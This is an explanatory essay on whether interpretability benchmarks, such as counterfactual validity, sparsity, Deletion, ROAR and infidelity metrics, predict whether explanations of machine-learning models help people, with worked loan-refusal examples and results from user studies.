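# Do interpretability benchmarks predict whether explanations help people?

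## What is being tested, and on whom

Researchers in explainable AI try to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Many of their methods are separate procedures that generate explanations of a model's outputs after it has been trained. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, counted 100 methods for one type of explanation alone. Researchers mostly rank the methods by scores that a computer calculates without anyone reading the explanations, often on synthetic data where the right explanation is known in advance. Whether the high-scoring methods also help people to predict, correct or use a model is a separate empirical question.

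A bank's model might refuse a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the application influenced the refusal: for example, −0.6 for income, −0.3 for existing debts and +0.1 for years in the same job. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduces the idea with an example in which the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Both explanations can be accurate about the same model. Only the counterfactual gives the applicant a target income, but it leaves out the debts and job history that the attribution scores. An applicant, a loan officer and an auditor might well disagree about which explanation is more useful, and their opinions would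 not establish which one helps them more.

The example is tidier than banking practice. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) notes that counterfactual advice to loan applicants does not seem to exist outside the research literature. The closest equivalent is the American system of reason codes. One code gives the reason for refusal as too many bank cards with high balances, without specifying how many.

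### How a counterfactual explanation is computed

A counterfactual explanation comes out of a search. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\; \ell\big(h(x'),\,y'\big) + C\cdot\theta(x',x)$$

The original input $x$ is the application as filed, and $x'$ is a candidate for the altered application. The function $h$ is the model, so $h(x')$ is the model's decision on the altered application, and $y'$ is the decision the applicant wanted. The loss $\ell$ penalizes any gap between those two decisions. The distance $\theta$ penalizes moving away from the original application, and $C$ sets the weight of that penalty. "Arg min" means that the search returns the $x'$ with the smallest total.

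Suppose that income is the only feature, that the loss is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and that £10,000 of income is one unit of distance. The search minimises the loss plus $C$ times the distance. This total is 1 for the unchanged application and 1.5 times $C$ for an income of £45,000, the lowest the model approves. The search therefore returns £45,000 only if $C$ is below two thirds. If $C$ is larger, it returns the unchanged application, which doesn't explain the refusal. Wachter and colleagues put the weight on the loss instead, and raise it step by step until the model's output is close enough to the target.

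The choice of distance function strongly affects the explanation an applicant receives. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to one student's data that would lower a slightly above-average prediction to the average, restricting race to its two recorded values. With plain squared differences as the distance, the search lowered the student's grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and the exam score from 39.0 to 38.4. When they scaled each difference by the feature's spread in the data, the search returned a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34. For another student, the unscaled distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

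No term in the formula represents what a reader learns. The distance term is based on the assumption that smaller changes make better explanations. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that confirmed which distance measure matches people's sense of closeness. Wachter and colleagues had themselves warned that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, since some features are hard or impossible for the applicant to alter.

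### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, and researchers still use their scheme. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing their real jobs, such as doctors making diagnoses or loan officers reviewing refusals. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a demanding baseline for it, which is how well human-written explanations help other people with the same task. Human-grounded evaluation also tests explanations on people, but it simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. It is cheaper, draws on a larger pool of participants, and suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure.

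Functional evaluation, also called functionally grounded evaluation, involves no people. A formula scores the explanation, and the score serves as a proxy for the explanation's quality. One such score is sparsity, the number of features a counterfactual changes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that this third level is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. A researcher who shows that a new method gives sparser explanations than its rivals is therefore assuming that someone else has shown, in experiments with people, that sparsity is worth having. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical, but a finished method for explaining loan refusals would probably not qualify under either.

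*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature that optimises its methods for computed metrics and implicitly assumes that those metrics track human understanding. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) finds the same habit in work on counterfactuals, where researchers routinely use sparsity and proximity (the distance between the original input and its counterfactual) as measures of quality and rarely check them against human judgement.

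### Forward simulation and counterfactual simulation

Two of the human-grounded tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed ask participants to simulate the model. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when that output is wrong. For example, a participant who would approve a loan application should still answer "refused" if that is the model's output.

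An explanation may reveal the answer that participants are asked to give. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that the output of LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant can read off the decision. Counterfactual explanations inherently reveal the decision, because telling an applicant what would have secured the loan also tells them that the model refused it. Participants can then answer correctly without learning anything about how the model works. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by explaining one set of inputs and testing participants on another.

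In Hase and Bansal's version of counterfactual simulation, a participant sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input, such as the same applicant with £5,000 more income and one more credit card. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described a different task, in which participants work out what must change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal preferred predictions because they are easier to collect in large numbers than creative edits. The term is still used for both tasks. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the prediction task, while *Rules or Weights?* (2026) has users change an attribute so that the model's prediction flips. Their results are not interchangeable, because a participant can often pass the editing task with an extreme change, such as raising the income to £1 million, without knowing at what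 income the model's output changes. From here on, counterfactual simulation means the prediction task.

Counterfactual simulation is also easily confused with counterfactual explanations. The first is a test that researchers give participants, while the second is a kind of explanation they show them, and a study can use either without the other. Hase and Bansal used counterfactual simulation to assess five kinds of explanation, including LIME, which produces no counterfactuals. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used counterfactual explanations without counterfactual simulation. They showed people counterfactual explanations of an app's verdicts on whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, then had them predict its verdicts on new drivers. When a study uses both, leakage is again a risk, because an explanation that gives £45,000 as a sufficient income nearly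 gives away the answer to a test question about the same applicant on £46,000.

### Understanding, performance and liking

Accurately predicting a model's behavior is evidence that someone understands the model. Studies of explanations also measure whether people do a task better with an explanation and whether they like the explanation, and it is easy to report one of these measures as if it were another.

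Understanding a model means knowing how it behaves. Simulation tests, in which people predict the model's output, measure part of that understanding. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding, and some of their participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong rule.

Task performance is what people achieve with an explanation, such as when a rejected applicant gets a loan the following year or a loan officer catches a mistaken refusal. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change for a better result. The last two are largely matters of performance. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) measured performance and understanding separately, using a game in which players choose plants to feed a pack of imaginary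 aliens. The size of the pack measures performance, and survey questions about which plants mattered measure explicit understanding.

Liking covers satisfaction, ratings of trust and any other opinion of the explanation, including people's ratings of their own understanding. Liedeker and colleagues asked participants to rate counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. A single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so participants appear to have answered all five questions with their overall opinion of the counterfactual.

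*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists trust calibration, knowing when to trust a model and when not to, among the things user studies commonly measure. Calibration counts as performance because it shows in people's decisions, whereas a rating of how much they trust the system is an opinion.

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving another. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues found counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones ("John was over the limit because he drank 5 units") but predicted the app's verdicts no better with them. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped. People can also understand a model better but perform worse with it. Kuhl and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others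 in which people found a simple, transparent model easier to simulate but were worse at noticing its mistakes. Baer and colleagues object to experiments that measure only the joint accuracy of a person and an AI, because a person can score well by deferring to a good model without understanding it.

### What it would mean to validate a benchmark

Validating a benchmark means showing that its scores are related to one of these human outcomes. Researchers could mean any of three relationships, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

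One kind of prediction is agreement in ranking, meaning that people do better with explanations from methods that score higher on the benchmark. This is enough for someone choosing among finished methods. To check it, researchers score several methods, test each on people and correlate the results. But a correlation can arise for reasons unrelated to the score. Baer and colleagues point out that explanation methods also differ in visual appearance, sparsity and complexity, any of which might be what helps or hinders the reader.

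A developer who tunes a method to raise its score assumes that a higher score, all else equal, causes better human performance. To test this, a researcher has to vary only the scored property and randomly assign participants to its different levels. The effect may be real even where methods rank differently by score than by human performance, if it is small and other differences between the methods outweigh it.

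A bank deciding whether to print explanations in its refusal letters needs more than a ranking of methods, because even the top-ranked method may not help its customers. It also needs a threshold, the score at which explanations begin to help. Measuring that help requires a comparison group that receives no explanation or only simple information such as inputs and outputs. There may also be an upper threshold, beyond which a better score makes no difference to people. Baer and colleagues found that people made worse predictions from explanations that were 70% correct than from fully correct ones, but their comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive.

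Any such result is evidence primarily about the task and participants studied. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large matrix with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and measured human performance in each cell. Researchers could use it to learn which methods suit which applications. They expected the matrix to be expensive to fill because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

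### How often researchers test on people

Published counts suggest that most of that matrix is empty. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest, covering 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the Scopus database. Only 253 mentioned some form of human testing in their title or abstract. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

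The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "experiment" or "feedback". The list did not include "study", so the search missed abstracts that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues estimate that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers, while about 17% proposed a new evaluation metric and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked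 only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The survey also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The number of participants and their backgrounds matter as much as the number of studies. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as tested, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the participant thought the method was explainable, which at best measures whether people liked the method.

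Work on counterfactual explanations has a somewhat better record of user testing, though the count is older. Keane and colleagues found user studies in 36 of 117 papers (31%). In 21% of the papers, the user study tested a specific method for generating counterfactuals. (Warren and colleagues later gave 21% as the share with any user testing, which understates it.) Many of the studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation at all. That comparison can show that counterfactuals help, but not that a method with better proximity scores helps more than its rivals. Showing that requires testing at least two methods on comparable people, which only 7 of the 100 papers that introduced a method had done.

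## What computational benchmarks measure

Researchers benchmark a method for generating counterfactuals by running it on every input in a test set, scoring each result and averaging the scores. They benchmark a feature attribution method by testing whether the features it ranks highest drive the model's output. Both procedures depend on choices that can determine which method scores best.

### Scores for counterfactual explanations

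The most basic score is validity, the share of counterfactuals that do change the model's decision. With $h$ for the model and $y'$ for the desired decision, as before, *FlowCF* (2026) and most other work on counterfactuals calculate it over $n$ test inputs as

$$\text{Validity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(h(x'_i)=y'\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Failures are common. Liedeker and colleagues ran a method from a public software library on three datasets, and it found valid counterfactuals for between 42% and 50% of the test inputs.

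Researchers often calculate the other scores over the valid counterfactuals alone, which makes a method look better if it succeeds only where a small change is enough. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) warns that the good distance scores of Glacier, a method for time series, mean little because so few of its counterfactuals are valid. On one standard dataset in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), Glacier's counterfactuals were closer to the originals than those of the paper's new method (a distance of 4.06 against 9.87), but only 36% of them were valid, against 100% for the new method.

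Sparsity and proximity measure the size of the change. For an input with $d$ features, Liedeker and colleagues define them as

$$\text{Sparsity}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{1}(x_j\neq x'_j)\qquad\qquad\text{Proximity}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lvert x_j-x'_j\rvert$$

Sparsity (the number of features changed) and proximity (the total size of the changes) can rank the same counterfactuals differently. Lower is better for both. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who earns £20,000, and each feature is scaled from 0 to 1, with a £100,000 range for income. Counterfactual A changes only income, raising it by 0.6 to £80,000. Counterfactual B raises income by 0.15 to £35,000, and also changes debts and years in the job by 0.15 each. A scores better on sparsity because it changes one feature instead of three, but B scores better on proximity because its changes total 0.45 instead of 0.60.

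Defining proximity differently can reverse the order again. If B changed its three features by 0.25 each, it would rank below A on total change (0.75) but above A on Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares (0.43). *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, uses Euclidean distance for continuous features. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that all of its counterfactual metrics except validity and sparsity depend on a distance function, and that researchers usually default to a generic one. Definitions of sparsity also vary. FlowCF reports the fraction of features changed, while one of the two test protocols in *CounterFlowNet* (2026) reports the fraction left unchanged, so a higher score is better.

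Sparsity and proximity can conflict, but they don't have to. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared several methods, and the sparser ones also tended to have better proximity.

A small change can still describe an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Several metrics try to catch this. Closeness is the average distance from the counterfactual to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the training data, written $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(k)}$:

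$$\text{Closeness}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x'-x_{(i)}\rVert_1$$

Liedeker and colleagues set $k$ to 5. CEL instead fits a statistical model to the data and reports how probable the counterfactual is under it. The trust score divides the counterfactual's distance from the nearest examples of any other class by its distance from the nearest examples of the class the model now assigns it, so a high score means the counterfactual is well inside its new class.

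The oracle score brings in a second model, trained separately on the same task, and multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the desired decision:

$$\text{Oracle score}=\hat P_1(y'\mid x')\cdot\hat P_2(y'\mid x')$$

If the lender's model gives the altered application a 90% chance of approval and the second model gives it 40%, the score is 0.36. The second model is included because a change that works on only one model probably exploits a quirk of that model. But the applicant has to deal with the lender's model, including its quirks, and a counterfactual that accurately reveals one of them scores badly.

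Two further metrics concern which features change. Diversity, as Liedeker and colleagues define it, is high when the changed features are unrelated to one another. With $C$ for the set of changed features, they average over all pairs in it:

$$\text{Diversity}=\frac{2}{\lvert C\rvert(\lvert C\rvert-1)}\sum_{i<j\,\in\,C}\big(1-\text{NMI}(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

NMI, or normalised mutual information, is 0 when one feature carries no information about the other and 1 when it determines the other. Counterfactual A has no diversity score at all, because a single changed feature makes no pairs. Elsewhere the word usually refers to how much several counterfactuals for the same input differ. Completeness takes the five features that matter most according to SHAP, a widely used attribution method, and gives the share of their total importance that belongs to features the counterfactual changes:

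$$\text{Completeness}=\frac{\sum_{i\in C\cap T}\lvert\phi_i\rvert}{\sum_{i\in T}\lvert\phi_i\rvert}$$

Here $T$ is the set of the top five features and $\phi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The score is computed from existing attributions, so it can be no more reliable than they are.

### Adding a plausibility constraint

Instead of scoring plausibility afterwards, a developer can build it into the search. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, add one condition to the basic optimisation problem:

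$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\;\ell\big(h(x'),y'\big)+C\cdot\theta(x',x)\qquad\text{subject to } x'\in\mathcal{P}$$

$C$ is again the weight on distance, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible inputs, the only ones the search can return. This restriction guards against counterfactuals that flip the output through changes too small for a person to notice, which explain very little. Some methods define $\mathcal{P}$ as the regions where training data are dense. Kuhl and colleagues allowed only the training examples themselves, so their search selects from real cases.

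Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can increase its distance from the original. Among counterfactuals that secure the desired decision, the closest plausible one is at least as far from the original as the closest one overall, because the minimum over a restricted set can never be lower than the minimum over the full set. Suppose that £45,000 is the lowest income at which the model would approve an applicant, but that no past applicant with the same debts and job history earned that much. A lookup of past applicants might return someone who earned £47,000 and had one fewer credit card, which is worse on both proximity and sparsity.

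The published benchmarks show the same trade-off. In CounterFlowNet, lowering the weight on plausibility improved proximity and sparsity. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* reports the reverse. Its method scored much better than Glacier on a plausibility measure (0.19 against 1.42, lower being better), but its counterfactuals were further from the originals. The paper adds that the better score was expected, because the method's search minimises a term directly aligned with that measure. Rankings on a single metric therefore partly reflect which developers optimised for it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the plausibility constraint helps people learn.

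### Removing the important features

A feature attribution proposes no alternative input, so researchers check its ranking of the features instead. If the top-ranked features really drive the output, removing them should change it quickly. The Deletion metric does this one feature at a time. Let $s$ be the model's score for the class it predicted, $u_{1:i}$ the $i$ features that the attribution ranks highest, and $\Pi(x,u_{1:i})$ the input after some replacement value has taken their place. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, define

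$$\text{Deletion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}s\big(\Pi(x,u_{1:i})\big)$$

A faithful ranking makes the score drop sharply early on, so lower is better. Insertion instead starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the top-ranked features first.

Removing a feature from a model's input means replacing it with another value, and that value can determine which attribution method gets the best Deletion score. Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models. Suppose a model multiplies one feature by 2 and another by 1, then adds the results. An input with the values 1 and 3 gets a score of 2 + 3 = 5. Saliency ranks features by weight, so it puts the first feature on top. Gradient-Input ranks them by weight times value, so it puts the second on top.

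| Attribution method | Replace the feature with zero | Subtract random noise averaging 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 |
| Gradient-Input | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 |

Gradient-Input wins with zeros and Saliency wins with noise, although the model, the input and the explanations are the same. (The published proof adds the noise, which would raise the score when the weights are positive. The stated ranking holds if the noise is subtracted, as here.)

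The instability is at least as bad in large networks. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and Deletion's ranking changed markedly depending on what replaced the removed pixels. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because about 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the model's training data. The score therefore mostly reflects how the model handles strange images. They also found a trade-off among the usual replacements, because those that removed more information produced stranger images. Filling the gap with realistic scenery has a different problem. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow, and the score will barely change.

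Retraining is one way to deal with the unfamiliar images that removing features creates. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers remove the features that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test input, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, so the gaps' unfamiliarity should not lower its accuracy. But it is not the model that the attributions explained. And if accuracy holds up, the removed features may have been useless, or the remaining ones may carry the same information.

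The shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer. Cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the new model can learn to recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that this information leak is significant for popular attribution methods on real data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the explanation's quality, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

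### Overlap with a known region

The other family of faithfulness metrics, which Baer and colleagues call localisation-based, leaves the input intact and compares the part that an explanation highlights with a part that researchers already know to be decisive. Suppose the decisive region covers 100 pixels and the explanation highlights 80, of which 60 lie inside the region. Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Intersection over union divides the 60 shared pixels by the 120 that lie in either area, which gives 50%. A cruder version, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the decisive region.

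These scores are easy to calculate and need no replacement values, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the comparison leaves out the model. In the husky example, an accurate explanation highlights the snow and scores close to zero against an outline of the dog. An explanation that highlights the dog gets a top score even though it misdescribes the model.

### Planting the right answer

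Synthetic benchmarks are meant to close this gap by controlling what the model could have learned. For *M4*, a benchmark of attribution methods, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) painted small patches onto photographs, reversed those photographs' labels, and trained a model on the images. They reason that the model could predict the reversed labels correctly only by using the patches, so a good explanation of a patched image should highlight the patch.

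The argument is strong when a model can get the right label only by using the planted feature. Otherwise it conflates two kinds of right answer that *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates, the feature that determines the label in the data and the feature that determines the model's output. An explanation of the model should match the second, even when the model has learned something spurious. High accuracy does not prove that the two features are the same. If every image with a patch also happened to be slightly brighter, a model could score 100% using brightness alone.

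Baer and colleagues make the same objection to benchmarks that treat accuracy as proof, and *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that nothing guarantees a network will use the features that generated the labels. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the planted importance scores disagree with the decision boundary that a small trained network learned, so an explanation that described the network correctly could lose points.

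*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic datasets with handcrafted neural networks whose workings are known exactly, so the correct attributions are also known. But handcrafted networks may not behave like trained ones, so a method that passes these tests could still fail on a trained network.

### Measuring what the model uses: Two4Two

The alternative is to train a model in the ordinary way and then measure what it relies on. Two4Two, a generator of synthetic images (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), makes this possible. It draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from four spine blocks and four leg blocks. One pair of legs moves inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. Researchers can set the animal's colour, the background colour, the roundness of the blocks, the posture and the position separately, and can make any of them depend on the type of animal.

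Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, planted two such biases. Within a narrow range of leg positions, they made either animal equally likely. Stretchies in that range tended to be red and Peekies blue, so a model could use colour to help tell them apart. They tied the roundness of the blocks to the type of animal only where the legs already identified it, so roundness added no information. The background and the posture were unrelated to the type.

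Their network classified 96.7% of test images correctly, but they could not tell from this figure which of these attributes the network used. To find out, they compared pairs of images that differed in one attribute. They counted how often the predicted animal flipped and took the median change in the logit, the raw score whose sign decides the prediction. They also fitted a straight line relating the change in the attribute to the change in the logit. The fit's R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the logit that the line accounts for.

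| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The legs have the largest effect, and colour is clearly second. Below that, the ranking again depends on the measure. Changing the shape of the blocks causes slightly more flips than bending, but bending and rotation both change the logit more than shape does. Only R² clearly separates shape from the other two. Rounder blocks pushed the output fairly consistently towards one animal, while a new background or posture could push it in either direction. So the network had learned to use the shape of the blocks although it didn't need to,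 which nobody could have confidently predicted from how the data was generated.

R² could also miss a nonlinear pattern entirely, such as a model favouring Stretchy for both very red and very blue backgrounds. Sixt and colleagues treated legs, colour and shape as relevant and the background and posture as irrelevant, and used these labels as the answer key for a study with 240 participants. The key is reasonable, but they had to use judgement to turn three columns of numbers into a yes or no for each attribute.

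Two4Two also shows a limit of overlap scores. The generator supplies a mask that marks which pixels belong to the animal, but the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same pixels. A heatmap can therefore match the mask perfectly without showing whether the model responded to colour or block shape.

### Metrics that rank the same explanations differently

If the various faithfulness metrics measured one underlying quality, their rankings would broadly agree. Li and colleagues tested this by applying five of them to the same attributions. Two of the five build on Deletion. The first measures the average drop in the model's output as the most important features disappear. The second measures the gap between removing the least important features first and removing the most important first. A consensus score measures how similar an explanation is to the average explanation across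 several models, and a patch score measures overlap with the planted patches. The fifth metric is infidelity. It changes the input by a random amount $I$, uses the attributions $\phi$ to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

For ResNet-50 and three well-known attribution methods, with random numbers for comparison, the results were:

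| Method | Average drop ↑ | Gap between orders ↑ | Consensus ↑ | Infidelity ↓ | Patch overlap ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random pixel scores | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |

Each of the three methods ranks first on at least one metric. GradCAM ranks first on three metrics, but on average drop it scores hardly better than random numbers. Patch overlap clearly separates real methods from random ones, but it can't show which real method is best because all three score at the ceiling.

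Across all their combinations of model and method, Li and colleagues found some agreement between metrics. The gap between orders correlated with the consensus score at 0.58. The consensus score correlated with infidelity at −0.59, which also counts as agreement because lower infidelity is better. But the average drop had almost no correlation with either consensus or infidelity. Liedeker and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, but this is true of only some pairs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that earlier work by Tomsett and others found less agreement, with a method that came top on one metric often coming bottom on another.

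Better measurement would not remove all of these conflicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity and two other common metrics can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. The other two apply to explanations that pick out a set of features $R$ as the important ones:

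$$\text{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\qquad\text{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $x^{R}$ keeps only the chosen features and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps everything else. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the chosen features are enough to maintain the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the output falls when they are removed.

The two can conflict in a loan model with some redundancy. Suppose the model starts from a 5% probability of refusal, adds 60 percentage points if the applicant has a low income, low savings or both, and adds 30 for a missed payment. An applicant with all three problems has a 95% probability of refusal. One explanation is the low income, and another is the missed payment.

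With only the low income, the probability falls from 95% to 65%, and with only the missed payment it falls to 35%. The sufficiency scores are therefore 30 and 60 points, so the income explanation scores better (a smaller drop is better). Removing the low income leaves the probability at 95%, because the low savings have the same effect. Removing the missed payment lowers it to 65%. The comprehensiveness scores are therefore 0 and 30 points, so the missed-payment explanation scores better (here a larger drop is better).

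Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "accurately reflects the model" does not specify what an explanation claims or which comparisons are relevant to that claim, so anyone who picks a metric has to justify it by how the explanation will be used. An applicant who wants to know what to fix should probably prefer the second answer, since a higher income alone would change nothing. An auditor might prefer the first answer if the goal is to find out what was enough to make refusal likely.

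### What a score can establish without people

Computed scores are still good at catching explanations that misdescribe the model. Li and colleagues describe a test by Adebayo and others that replaces a model's learned parameters with random ones. An explanation that hardly changes afterwards cannot have depended on what the model learned, however convincing it looks. Random attributions fail most of the tests in M4 by a wide margin. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that can detect fairwashing, the use of misleading explanations to make an unfair model look fair. An applicant with a single refusal letter would have little chance of spotting fairwashing, and a survey of reader satisfaction would not reveal it.

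Two explanations can get the same score even when they differ in ways that matter to a reader. The deletion score depends only on the order in which an attribution ranks the features, so importance scores of 0.60 and 0.30 get the same result as 0.31 and 0.30, though a loan applicant would draw very different conclusions from them. A counterfactual's proximity score is the same whether the applicant reads "£15,000 more income" or a row of figures scaled from 0 to 1. Computed scores can be used to rule out explanations that are false about the model, but they don't measure whether people learn anything from the explanations that remain.

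## Studies that correlate benchmark scores with human results

The easiest way to check a benchmark against people is to correlate its scores with human results for the same explanations. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. Most published correlations between computed scores and human results are weak. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace user studies with benchmarks, although several of the studies were too small to detect any but the strongest relationships.

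### Predicting the model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods on three image tasks. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each method on each task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's output for each, then predicted the output for seven new images. Most also saw a heatmap with each image they studied, but nobody saw one while predicting, so a heatmap could not reveal the answer.

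The measure of a method's usefulness, called Utility, compares people who studied with explanations to people who studied without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\mathbb{P}\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=h(x)\big)}{\mathbb{P}\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=h(x)\big)}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's output for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same images without them. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility score combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 images, and is about the average of the three ratios. On the first task, people who studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without explanations. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which gives a Utility of 1.34.

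The first task, Husky vs. Wolf, used a model that had learned to tell the animals apart by the background. It was wrong about half the images shown, so someone who simply named the animal would have predicted its output correctly half the time. The Leaves task used two plant families that people cannot easily separate by shape. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the model was again wrong about half the photographs shown.

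| Heatmap | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

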